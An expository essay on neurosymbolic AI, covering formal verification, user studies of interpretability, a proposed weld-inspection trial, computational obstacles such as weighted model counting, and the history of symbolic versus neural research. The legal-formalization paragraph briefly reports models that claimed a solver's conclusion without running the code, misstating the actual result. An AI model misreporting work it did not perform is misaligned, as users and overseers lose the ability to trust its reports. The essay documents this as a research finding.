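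One remedy is to change a number in the original problem and see whether the result changes. If halving the weight limit never affects the delivery plan, the program may have left the limit out. The survey reports that this technique raised Claude Opus's share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1%, which is still low. *FrontierOR* (2026) found that wrongly specified constraints were the largest group of errors for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%, while ordinary programming errors were the largest group for the newer Claude Fable 5. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show how often either model was wrong.

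### Medicine, law and driving

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, doubts that the method behind the Riemann proof will carry over to other fields. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that the method depended on Lean and Mathlib, and that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere. Medicine, for example, has no such resources. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors. Even a formal library of medicine that large could not define "healthy" as exactly as Mathlib defines a prime number.

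People can state particular properties of a program and prove those. A checker could confirm that a prescribing program never gives tetracycline to a child under eight, but not that the child's recorded age is right or that the rule suits every case. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling warns that symbolic knowledge loses accuracy in subjects whose rules have many exceptions. A clinical trial remains better evidence than a proof for most of what a hospital wants from a diagnostic program.

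Legal texts are often hard to formalize because of the text itself. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested models that translate legal texts for a solver, and found that they sometimes added incorrect assumptions. In some cases a model reported, without running the code, that a conclusion followed or that the text ruled it out, when the solver's actual result was that neither was true, as with the late-payment clause. In other cases the solver reached correct conclusions that the models missed when they reasoned alone. Even a perfect translator would not remove the difficulty, because lawyers may disagree about whether "if" in a contract means "only if", and until a court decides, there is no correct formula to compare the translation with.

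Driving is more promising because physics supplies part of the specification. Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, describes systems in which a network learns to control a vehicle and a symbolic component, based on a proof, keeps its actions safe. Suppose a car moves at speed v and can brake with deceleration d. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v² / 2d

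A car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, where it might brake at 8 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A monitor can override the network and brake whenever an obstacle is about to come closer than that. Engineers can then prove that the car always stops in time, whatever the network does.

On a wet road d might be only 5, and the car would need 40 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is now false. Platzer notes that logic can draw conclusions from the fact that a road is wet, but recognising a wet road in an image is a job for a neural network. If that network makes a mistake, or has learned a reasoning shortcut, the car may hit something despite the proof. The proof is still useful because engineers no longer need to trust the network that steers, only the measurements and the few assumptions in the formula, which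 they can test separately.

### Whether using a tool counts as convergence

Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, calls the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a "massive vindication" of neurosymbolic AI, which he has recommended for 25 years. His main evidence is the agent's leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points. He describes this component as largely a big IF-THEN conditional in the style of classical symbolic AI. He also counts chatbots that run code as neurosymbolic, because the code performs part of the task.

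Some readers who discussed the essay online objected that Marcus had spent years criticising language models and was now claiming credit for the much weaker idea that they do better with a code interpreter. In their view, a model that runs Python is a neural system using a tool, much as a person uses a calculator.

The branch points are poor evidence, because almost all software has them. The program that loads application forms into the bank's lending network is full of conditions too, and nobody would call the network neurosymbolic because of them. Mättas and colleagues have a stricter test. The model has to produce an explicit artifact, such as a database query, program or proof, and a symbolic operator has to run or check it. Retrieving documents or calling tools isn't enough by itself, so a chatbot that looks up a web page fails. Claude Code passes when it writes a program and the computer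 runs it, and Alpöge's proof passes easily. Marcus is therefore right about Claude Code, but because of the code it writes rather than the code Anthropic's engineers wrote around it.

Other researchers accept such systems as neurosymbolic but want a closer connection. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025) argues that simply chaining a model to a symbolic tool is suboptimal, because the strict boundary between them prevents some of the benefits of combining them. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) counts models with tools as increasingly neurosymbolic, and says the tools provide guarantees that language models alone can't.

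Those guarantees are about correctness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes connecting a model to a solver as giving up some of the interpretability of rule extraction in exchange for stronger guarantees. So even if Marcus is right that the two traditions have converged in these systems, their success gives little support to premise 5, that a combination will be interpretable. A company that accepts Claude Code's programs because they pass its tests may understand them no better than mathematicians understand the 17 million lines. The company also has weaker grounds for trust than the mathematicians do, because tests check only some inputs, while a proof covers every case its statement describes.

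## What studies of combined systems have measured

Researchers often describe neurosymbolic systems as more interpretable and trustworthy than neural networks. Reviews of the field have found hundreds of these systems but very few experiments testing whether people understand them better or rely on them more wisely.

### Many systems, few tests on people

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. In 79, researchers extract rules or similar descriptions from a trained network, which stays purely neural. In another 71, they inject symbolic knowledge during training, often by adding a penalty to the loss. The remaining 123 present hybrids, in which symbolic reasoning helps to produce each answer and can leave a trace of its steps. Hybrids made up 8 of the 26 studies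 from 2017 to 2019 and 69 of the 146 since 2023.

Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods vary widely and that studies with human participants are scarce, though they don't give a number. Many of the benefits they list only describe the systems. For one emergency diagnosis system, the reported benefit is "transparent triage logic consistent with expert criteria". A hospital can't learn from this what happened when doctors used the system. Stan and colleagues still conclude that gains in trust, safety and compliance outweigh the drawbacks in many critical applications. There is little evidence for the gain in trust, and they cite the apartment price experiments as a warning that transparency can lead to misplaced trust.

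*Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel--Delétie and Sarker, 2025) reviews 54 papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022, all of which had trustworthiness as a central aim. All but two of the papers were about interpretability, but only five included a user study. According to the review, researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems and often don't check whether the explanations match how the system decides.

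Both reviews may have missed user studies. Stan and colleagues started with 49,836 records from four databases and kept only papers from highly ranked AI journals and conferences. A program then picked 535 of the remaining 3,749 as a representative sample for closer reading. Their list of conferences doesn't include CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where one would expect to find experiments with users. Michel--Delétie and Sarker did not search CHI either. Stan and colleagues report that removing the filter on journals and conferences did not change their qualitative conclusions. But their search missed important work on concept bottleneck models until peer reviewers pointed it out, probably because such papers seldom use words like "symbolic". The reviews therefore show only that user studies are rare within AI research.

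One reason for the shortage may be that many researchers think the design itself makes combined systems interpretable. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) holds that these systems are typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounds and the neural and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning. The first condition can fail when a trace lists thousands of steps, and the second when the neural part uses "red light" for a pedestrian. Even when both conditions hold, people may not benefit, as the apartment experiments showed.

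### The user studies that exist

The five papers with user studies in Michel--Delétie and Sarker's review present very different systems. One questions a patient about symptoms and works towards a diagnosis using a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities that can link symptoms to diseases. Another explains an AI agent's decisions using concepts the user has specified. A third shows which parts of the network a news story spread through contributed most to a model classifying the story as fake. Michel--Delétie and Sarker don't report what the participants in these studies did or how well they did. They also warn that researchers have no standard way of running such studies, so even good results would be hard to combine into general conclusions about neurosymbolic systems.

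Some experiments have tested the form of symbolic explanations. According to Stan and colleagues, Booth and colleagues (2019) found that the way a logical statement is written affects how well people can interpret it. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) found that people can understand extracted explanations better when an ontology, a formal vocabulary for a subject, links the model's raw inputs to concepts they know. These results help designers write better rules, but they don't show that rules are better than other explanations.

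People may also misread rules. A review by Kliegr and colleagues (2021) describes twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people interpret rule-based models. For example, someone may fixate on a particular number in a rule, or pay attention only to the rules that confirm what they already think. A welder who expects porosity could stop reading a trace once it mentions porosity.

### Measured, shown or merely claimed

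Mättas and colleagues provide the best comparison between evidence about interpretability and evidence about other benefits. They coded 152 papers into 313 entries according to the goal each system served, how its parts connected and what the connection was for. They then tagged the evidence. "Measured" means that the paper reports an experiment with a stated task, data and measure, and "formally shown" that it gives a proof or a checked property under stated assumptions. "Claimed" means that the paper asserts the benefit without either, and "not evaluated" that it did not examine the matter. Adding up the tags for each goal gives these totals:

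| Goal | Measured | Formally shown | Claimed | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 127 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Reliability | 54 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Understandability | 41 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Ethics | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

For understandability, 36 of the 83 tags (43%) are "claimed" or "not evaluated", compared with 9% for reliability and 4% for performance. Researchers nearly always report a measurement when they say that their system is more accurate, but often don't when they say that it is easier to understand. These figures count tags rather than papers, because some papers have several tags and others have none.

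The share is higher still in Mättas and colleagues' separate category for connections that support human oversight, such as monitoring, auditing and review. Of the 16 understandability tags in this category, seven are "measured", seven "claimed" and two "not evaluated".

A study can count as a measurement here without testing the system on people. Reporting an extracted tree's fidelity, for example, measures something about understandability even if nobody has read the tree. Similarly, a program can replace a bottleneck model's wrong concepts with the true ones and record how much the answers improve. This shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve, but not how many wrong concepts a tired radiologist would notice.

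The totals depend on one team's judgment about which papers to include and how to tag them, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 43% and 4% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. It probably exists because a researcher can measure accuracy on a standard dataset in an afternoon, while measuring understanding requires recruiting people.

### What a loss of accuracy costs

The reviews contain more evidence about accuracy. Stan and colleagues report that hybrids often match neural networks on artificial benchmarks, but that some are still a few points less accurate on real-world data. Michel--Délétie and Sarker found that many of the papers they reviewed claimed the best results yet on their tasks, and a few others claimed competitive ones. Some reported worse results or made no comparison with opaque models. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, so these results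 probably make combined systems look better than they are. They still show that a combined system need not be less accurate, which is half of premise 5.

Stan and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes settings, many people would accept a model that is 1–2% less accurate if they could audit it. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many mistakes the explanations help people catch. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers, but also overrules a share f of the right ones. Then

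final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If an opaque weld inspection network is wrong about 6% of welds, and an inspector corrects 20% of its mistakes without overruling any correct verdicts, 4.8% of the final decisions are wrong. If a combined system is wrong about 8% of welds, the inspector has to correct 40% of its mistakes to reach the same error rate. If the system's traces also lead her to overrule 1% of its correct verdicts, she has to correct just over half of its mistakes.

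So a loss of two percentage points in accuracy can require people to become twice as good at catching errors. In the experiments on explanations of neural networks, people usually improved much less than that, or not at all. A trace might help more, because it names a concept that an inspector can look for in the image. But the reviews don't report c both with and without a trace, and a factory would need both figures to decide.

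### What a fair test would need

According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a general survey, user studies of explanations typically measure how well people do the task, whether they know when to trust the model, and how much they say they understand and trust it.

People's own ratings of their understanding and trust are the easiest results to measure and the least informative. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations raised both ratings, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which even wrong explanations increased trust. A fair test should therefore focus on people's behavior rather than their ratings.

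In the weld inspection example, the test would randomly assign inspectors to four groups. The first would judge welds from photographs alone. The second would also see an AI verdict with a well-calibrated confidence figure. The third would see the verdict, the confidence figure and the best available explanation of a neural network, such as a heat map that researchers have checked against the network's behaviour. The fourth would see the verdict, the confidence figure and a trace from a combined system, such as "porosity detected, and porous welds fail the standard".

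The second group is needed because a confidence figure alone worked as well as explanations in experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Without the third group, a study could show that having an explanation helps, but not whether it matters that the explanation is symbolic.

All three groups with AI should see the same welds, the same verdicts and the same confidence figures. Researchers could arrange this by choosing welds on which the network and the combined system agree, including some that both get wrong. Any difference between the groups would then come from the explanation. Researchers would also have to compare the two systems' accuracy on an unselected set of welds, because the matched set would hide any loss of accuracy in the combined system.

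The wrong cases need particular care, because a trace can be wrong in different ways:

| Fault | What the trace shows | How an inspector could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The network takes a shadow for porosity | Porous, so reject | By looking for pores in the photograph |
| The network has learned to report every crack as porosity | Porous, so reject (the right verdict for the wrong reason) | By noticing the crack |
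| The rule has an exception that nobody wrote down | Porous, so reject, although this part may have small pores | By knowing the exception |

Reporting cracks as porosity is a reasoning shortcut, so researchers should also ask inspectors what is wrong with the weld and how to fix it. If inspectors who see the trace choose the wrong repair for cracks more often than inspectors who don't, the trace has made them worse at their job.

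*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) recommends measuring reliance with models that compare people's decisions with and without AI support case by case. For example, an inspector could judge each weld, see the AI's verdict and then judge the weld again. When her first verdict is right and the AI's is wrong, the comparison shows whether she keeps her verdict, catching the AI's error, or changes it because the AI misled her.

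However, this procedure may make people more careful than usual, as writing down an estimate first may have done in the apartment experiments. Some inspectors should therefore see the AI's verdict from the start, as they would in a factory, and researchers can compare them with the group that worked alone.

Researchers also need to test understanding separately. They could show inspectors a new weld, or an old one with a small change, and ask them to predict the system's decision. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) used colour and greyscale images to study whether explanations give people a correct picture of what a neural system can and can't do. A similar test for the weld system could blur some of the photographs and check whether inspectors realise that the system can no longer detect small pores.

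The number of participants matters more than many studies allow for. Suppose inspectors reject 40% of wrong verdicts with a heat map and 50% with a trace. A common rule of thumb gives the number of judgments per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two shares and d is the difference between them, so n is 16 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.1², or about 400. Only judgments of wrong verdicts count toward n. If each inspector judges ten of these, each group would need 40 inspectors if the judgments were independent. But one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, and a modest correlation of 0.1 raises the number by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 75 per group. Laypeople recruited online would be cheaper, but Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite evidence that explanations can help novices work with AI without necessarily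 helping experts.

A test of inspectors alone could still be unfair to combined systems, because readable rules may be most useful to auditors. Stan and colleagues recommend user studies or tests designed for auditors in high-stakes uses. Researchers could plant a fault in each system, such as a tendency to fail every weld from one supplier, and give auditors a day to find it. One group would examine the combined system using its rules, its concepts and a set of labelled photographs, and the other would examine the neural network using the best tools available. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised. They should also publish the code so that others can repeat the test. Mättas and colleagues note that a 2025 review by Colelough and Regli included only papers with available code.

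## Technical obstacles to combined systems

Even if a fair test showed that inspectors do better work with a combined system's traces, engineers would still have to train such systems, run them fast enough and supply them with correct rules. They have remedies for most of these difficulties, but some replace readable rules with something nobody can read, which weakens premise 5.

### Learning in small steps

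Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but a logical rule's output usually stays the same when its input changes slightly. Suppose a system rejects a weld if the network's score for "porous" is above 0.5, and a porous weld scores 0.30. The system wrongly accepts the weld, and would do the same at 0.29 or 0.31. The verdict's derivative with respect to the score is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to adjust the network to correct the error.

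Fuzzy logic, which Logic Tensor Networks use, avoids this with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. But there are many ways to define even a simple "and", and van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, found many of the standard definitions highly unsuitable for learning. Suppose a rule requires ten statements to be true, and the network gives each a truth of 0.8. Three common definitions give these results:

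| Truth of "A and B" | Truth of all ten | Effect of raising one statement slightly | Truth of "porous and not porous" if "porous" is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two | 0.8 | None | 0.5 |
| Their product | 0.11 | A small rise | 0.25 |
| Their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | None | 0 |

The last definition always makes a contradiction false, as ordinary logic does, but here it gives the network nothing to learn from. The product lets the network learn but makes a contradiction a quarter true. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiments, the largest gains came from unusual combinations of definitions that "no longer satisfy the usual logical laws". Someone who reads the rules as ordinary logic may therefore misjudge what the training rewarded.

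Probabilities keep the exact meaning of logical statements. For example, the probability of "porous and not porous" is always zero. But the system then has to consider statements jointly, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

Some systems learn the rules themselves in a soft form and round them afterwards. During training, each unit in a differentiable logic gate network is a weighted mixture of simple logical operations. After training, the unit keeps only the operation with the largest weight. In an example from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), a unit has a weight of 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A or B". It outputs 0 if neither A nor B is true, 0.6 if only B is true, 0.7 if only A is true, and 1 if both are true. This is closest to "A or B", but rounding picks "A". An engineer can read the rounded rule to see what the finished system does, but not what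 the network had learned before rounding.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces the loss from rounding by adding random noise to the choice of operations during training. But according to *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026), even if rounding changed nothing, the largest weights might not give the best set of discrete rules.

Engineers can also leave the rules as they are. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* calls it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable. One method, I-MLE, runs an ordinary solver several times with slightly altered scores from the network, then compares the solutions to estimate how the scores should change. This takes more solver runs and gives only an estimate of the gradient, but the rules stay exact and readable.

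### Counting the possible cases

A system that uses probabilities has to add up the probabilities of all the cases that satisfy its rules. Researchers call this weighted model counting. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example, which one can restate in terms of welds. A network gives independent probabilities of 0.5 that a weld is cracked, 0.1 that it is porous and 0.25 that the welder moved too fast. There are two rules: the weld is cracked or porous, and if it is porous, the welder moved too fast. Four of the eight possible cases satisfy both:

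| Cracked | Porous | Too fast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |

The weighted model count is their sum, 0.475.

Each additional statement doubles the number of cases. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Maene and colleagues prove that training is just as hard, because the derivative for one probability is the difference between two counts:

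∂(count)/∂P(porous) = count if porous − count if not porous = 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25

They also show that even approximating this derivative with a guaranteed relative accuracy is intractable in general.

In DeepProbLog's task of adding numbers shown in images, the number of possible readings grows exponentially with the number of digits. Two N-digit numbers have 10²ᴺ joint readings, or 100 million if N is 4. Sampling readings at random hardly helps at first, because so few give the correct sum. If that sum is 3916, only 3,917 of the 100 million readings fit. In Maene and colleagues' experiment, random sampling estimated the gradient well only after about 700 steps of training with exact calculation, when the network had become more confident.

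The usual remedy is to reorganise the calculation. In the weld example, it can be split into two cases. If the weld isn't porous, it must be cracked, and if it is porous, the welder must have moved too fast. The count is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475, which takes two multiplications instead of eight. A compiler can turn many sets of rules into circuits of additions and multiplications like this one. Compilation may take a long time, but the system can then reuse the circuit with new probabilities for every image.

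Addition has a similar structure, because each column affects the next only through the carry. The first column has 100 combinations of digits, and each later column has 200, including the carry. Adding two four-digit numbers therefore involves 700 combinations instead of 100 million. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that circuits arranged this way scale efficiently, and its experiments include 100-digit numbers.

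Less suitable circuits grow quickly as the problem gets larger. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) report 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. KLay arranges a circuit in layers so that a graphics processor can calculate many nodes at once. For two-digit addition, this reduced the time for one pass through the training data from 323 seconds with ordinary DeepProbLog to 1.25 seconds, without approximation.

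Exact methods still fail on some problems. A 9 × 9 Sudoku grid has 9⁸¹ possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid, and *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that no known compiler can produce a usable circuit for it. The common shortcut is to multiply the probabilities of the rules as if they were independent. In the weld example this gives 0.55 × 0.925 ≈ 0.51 instead of 0.475, because both rules involve porosity. Sudoku has 810 rules, each of which forbids two particular cells from having the same digit. A randomly filled grid satisfies each rule with probability 8/9, so the shortcut implies 9⁸¹ × (8/9)⁸¹⁰, or about 7 × 10³⁵, valid grids, which is about 100 trillion times too many. The error also depends on how the developers encode the rules, and with another encoding the paper's estimate was close to zero.

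A network can sometimes learn well from such poor estimates. With this shortcut, networks recognised close to 99% of the digits in the paper's Sudoku tasks. They did much worse on longer additions and multiplications, probably because the shortcut lets one column produce a carry that isn't counted in the next. Maene and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested fast approximations on 33 relatively easy problems from model counting competitions, and none could consistently find probabilities that satisfied the rules.

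*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* proposes a more accurate method, APRICOT, which represents the rules as chains of small tables of numbers and compresses the chains as it combines them. In one comparison on 6 × 6 Sudoku, the count was off by a factor of about 20 with a setting that took 42.4 seconds, and by a factor of about 93 with one that took 5.1 seconds. On the full 9 × 9 grid, some heavily compressed versions estimated the total well but were poor at telling valid grids from invalid ones. An approximate circuit can therefore give a plausible number without representing the rules people think it does.

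These remedies affect interpretability in different ways. Nobody can read a circuit with a million nodes, but an exact circuit has the same meaning as the short program it came from, so people can read the program instead. A compressed circuit no longer has the same meaning as its program. A-NeSI trains neural networks to predict the result of the symbolic calculation. It can answer repeated questions quickly, but if the finished system relies on these predictions, a neural network has replaced the part people could read.

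Developers can reduce the harm from approximation by using it only during training. In the Sudoku experiments, the trained system passes the network's most likely digits to an ordinary solver, which applies the exact rules to produce the answer. However, this discards the network's uncertainty, which could have helped correct a misread digit. Developers can also use an algorithm that computes a range guaranteed to contain the answer. The user gets a less precise result, such as "between 0.46 and 0.49", but the rules still mean what they appear to mean.

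### Rules about every object

Some logical statements are difficult to represent in a neural network. Propositional logic deals with fixed statements, such as "weld 17 is porous". First-order logic can also make statements about all objects, such as "for every weld x, if x is porous, then x is defective". d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that networks can represent propositional logic and some logics of necessity and possibility, but only fragments of first-order logic. They attribute this limitation, which the AI pioneer John McCarthy called "propositional fixation", to the simple kind of unit that networks use.

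If each unit in a neural network stands for one statement, the network needs separate units for "weld 17 is porous" and "weld 18 is porous", and has none for a weld that nobody has made yet. Relations need even more units, since there are a million possible statements of the form "x is an ancestor of y" among 1,000 people. A symbolic program needs only a short definition with variables. It applies the definition by unification, which means finding values for the variables that make two expressions match. For example, "x is an ancestor of Mary" matches "Tom is an ancestor of y" if x is Tom and y is Mary. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb call unification "notoriously difficult to implement in neural networks".

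Later work has weakened this limit but not removed it. Llama3-70B learned an approximate form of variables without anyone building them in. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* describes Neural Logic Machines, which learned tasks such as sorting from small examples and then handled larger ones. These results show that networks can go beyond a fixed list of statements on some tasks, but they don't show that networks can represent every first-order statement.

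Logic Tensor Networks accept first-order rules but put them in the training loss instead of the network's structure. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends the language to sequences and graphs. In its example, a video shows a digit gradually appearing, and a rule requires that if the digit is complete in one frame, it is complete in the next. When the system calculates the truth of such a rule, "every frame" still covers only the frames in the data.

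Other researchers turn first-order rules into propositional ones by listing every concrete case. Maene and colleagues note that first-order systems usually end up doing this, which brings back the heavy computation that counting requires. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) works with OWL 2 DL, a rich ontology language, and uses computer-checked proofs to show that two ways of shortening the list don't affect what the network learns.

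Where the general rule ends up affects how interpretable the system is. If the rule is only in the loss function, a trace can't show it. If a symbolic program handles the variables, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb think is most practical at present, a person can still read one rule instead of a million separate statements.

### Why graphics processors struggle

Even when a symbolic calculation is small enough, it may run badly on the graphics processors that made large networks practical. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cognitive AI Systems*, measured three combined systems on a machine with such a processor. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured six more on a newer machine. These are the shares of running time that went to the symbolic part, including calculations with probabilities:

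| System | Task | Symbolic share |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Neural Network | Logic programs | 45.4% |
| Logic Tensor Network | Sorting examples into two classes | 52.0% |
| NVSA | Visual puzzles | 92.1% |
| AlphaGeometry | Geometry proofs | 63.8% |
| R²-Guard | Detecting unsafe content | 62.7% |
| GeLaTo | Writing text under constraints | 36.6% |
| Ctrl-G | Filling gaps in text | 63.9% |
| NeuroPC | Classification | 50.5% |
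| LINC | Logical reasoning | 34.8% |

The symbolic part of NVSA takes 92.1% of the running time, so even an infinitely fast neural network would shorten the total by only about 8%. The symbolic part is slow mainly because it is poorly suited to the hardware. *CogSys* (2025), which put its share of the running time at 87%, found that it did only 19% of the arithmetic.

A graphics processor is fastest when it does the same operation on many numbers that lie close together in memory. Multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a network does, is this kind of work. A logic program keeps branching, reads small pieces of data from all over memory, and often has to finish one step before starting the next. In Wan and colleagues' 2026 tests, matrix multiplication reached 96.8% of the processor's maximum computing rate, and logical operations only 14.7%. The symbolic part also can't start until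 the network has supplied its symbols.

The percentages in the table also depend on the neural part and the software. When the researchers gave LINC a smaller language model, the symbolic share rose from 34.8% to 65.5%, although the symbolic work was no harder. Maene and colleagues tested the effect of software on a path-finding task with a circuit of about 1.1 million nodes. Processing a batch of 128 examples on a graphics processor in the ordinary way took 18.9 seconds, longer than on a conventional processor. With KLay, it took 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 2.8 milliseconds for the neural part. For circuits like this one, better software removes most of the obstacle once the circuit has been built.

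Searching for a proof or compiling a circuit is hard to speed up. *XLOG* (2026) presents a system that does exact counting on a graphics processor, but in one comparison an established compiler on a conventional processor answered each query 45 to 100 times faster. Wan and colleagues instead designed a special chip, which they report is 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and portable graphics processors and completes a task in 0.8 seconds. Companies would have to decide that combined systems justify making such a chip.

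These remedies harm interpretability the least. KLay calculates the same result in a different order. Wan and colleagues' method also removes unlikely branches from probability calculations, which can change the numbers slightly, but it removes logical conditions only if they are redundant.

### Who writes the rules

*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) finds that most combined systems still need symbolic knowledge that people have written by hand. Writing it can take a lot of work, as Cyc showed, and the work continues after release. If a welding standard changes, someone has to find and revise every rule that depends on it. But revising a rule may be much easier than retraining a network, provided the system still applies the rule while running.

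Language models can now write first drafts of the rules for a combined system. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), they wrote the rules that a system needs to answer questions about images. Gemini-3 Pro's rules were almost perfectly accurate on every dataset and were also the most compact, which makes them easier for a person to check. But these datasets come with correct answers, so the researchers could test the rules automatically. A factory that turns a welding manual into rules may have no correct answers to test them against for rare defects.

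Older and smaller models often failed to write rules that a solver could run. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports that, with an earlier method, the share of translations that ran ranged from 1% to 94% depending on the model and the test. Translating one clause at a time raised this share from 1% to 58% for one small model and from 8% to 90% for a larger one. Accuracy on the translations that ran also improved by about 31% on average.

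A mistranslated rule can do more harm in a combined system than in a single calculation. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a language model turns written expertise into constraints, which the system uses both to train the network and to produce answers. If the language model omits a constraint, training may allow a reasoning shortcut that the full set would have excluded. If it adds a wrong constraint, the network may learn to misread images to satisfy it.

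Rules drafted by a language model are no less readable than rules written by people, and reviewing a rule normally takes less time than writing it. But reviewers may find it as hard as MYCIN's experts did to say why a rule is correct, and a fluent explanation from the language model could persuade them to accept a wrong rule. A company should therefore also test the drafts on cases whose answers it already knows, including some that the model has not seen.

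## The division between research communities

Toosi and colleagues recommend convergence without mentioning any of these technical difficulties. They see the historical division between the two traditions as the main obstacle, citing symbolic researchers' long scorn for neural networks and a citation map that puts the two groups in separate clusters. Both points are broadly true, but researchers may have good reasons to stay apart, and even good relations between the groups would not have produced a usable circuit for Sudoku.

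### How the two groups fell out

Toosi and colleagues take the history and the map from *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), which combines citation data with three interviews. All three interviewees were French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival of neural networks, so the livelier parts of the history come from the neural network side.

The two traditions began together. The 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neurons was about logic. The split came with the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy later wrote that he had invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of self-correcting machines to which early neural networks belonged. From 1964 to 1974, a small circle of symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the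 US Air Force and the research agency ARPA.

In 1969 two members of this circle, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks. Its best-known example is the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network without a middle layer outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and otherwise 0. To compute the exclusive or, it would have to meet four conditions:

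- With both inputs at 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first input at 1, the output is 1, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second input at 1, the output is 1, so w₂ > t.
- With both inputs at 1, the output is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. A middle layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the final unit can subtract the second result from the first. But researchers at the time had no well-known method for training middle layers.

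Cardon and colleagues call the book an excommunication. Funding for neural networks dried up, and the remaining work moved outside AI. But hostility from rivals can't be the only reason researchers abandoned neural networks, because the proof was correct and symbolic projects also lost funding in the same years. US funding for machine translation ended in 1966, and Stanford's robot Shakey later lost its military support.

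The journalist Robert Wright recalls in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton was still outside the mainstream when Wright interviewed him in 1983. In 1986, Hinton and others popularised backpropagation, which made it possible to train a network's middle layers. They published much of their work under the name "parallel distributed processing" because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. According to Cardon and colleagues, cheaper computers also helped, since outsiders no longer needed the large symbolic laboratories' machines.

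The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain in a symbolic system, since both sentences have the same parts in different places. A network might learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that designers who made this impossible would merely have built a symbolic system out of neurons.

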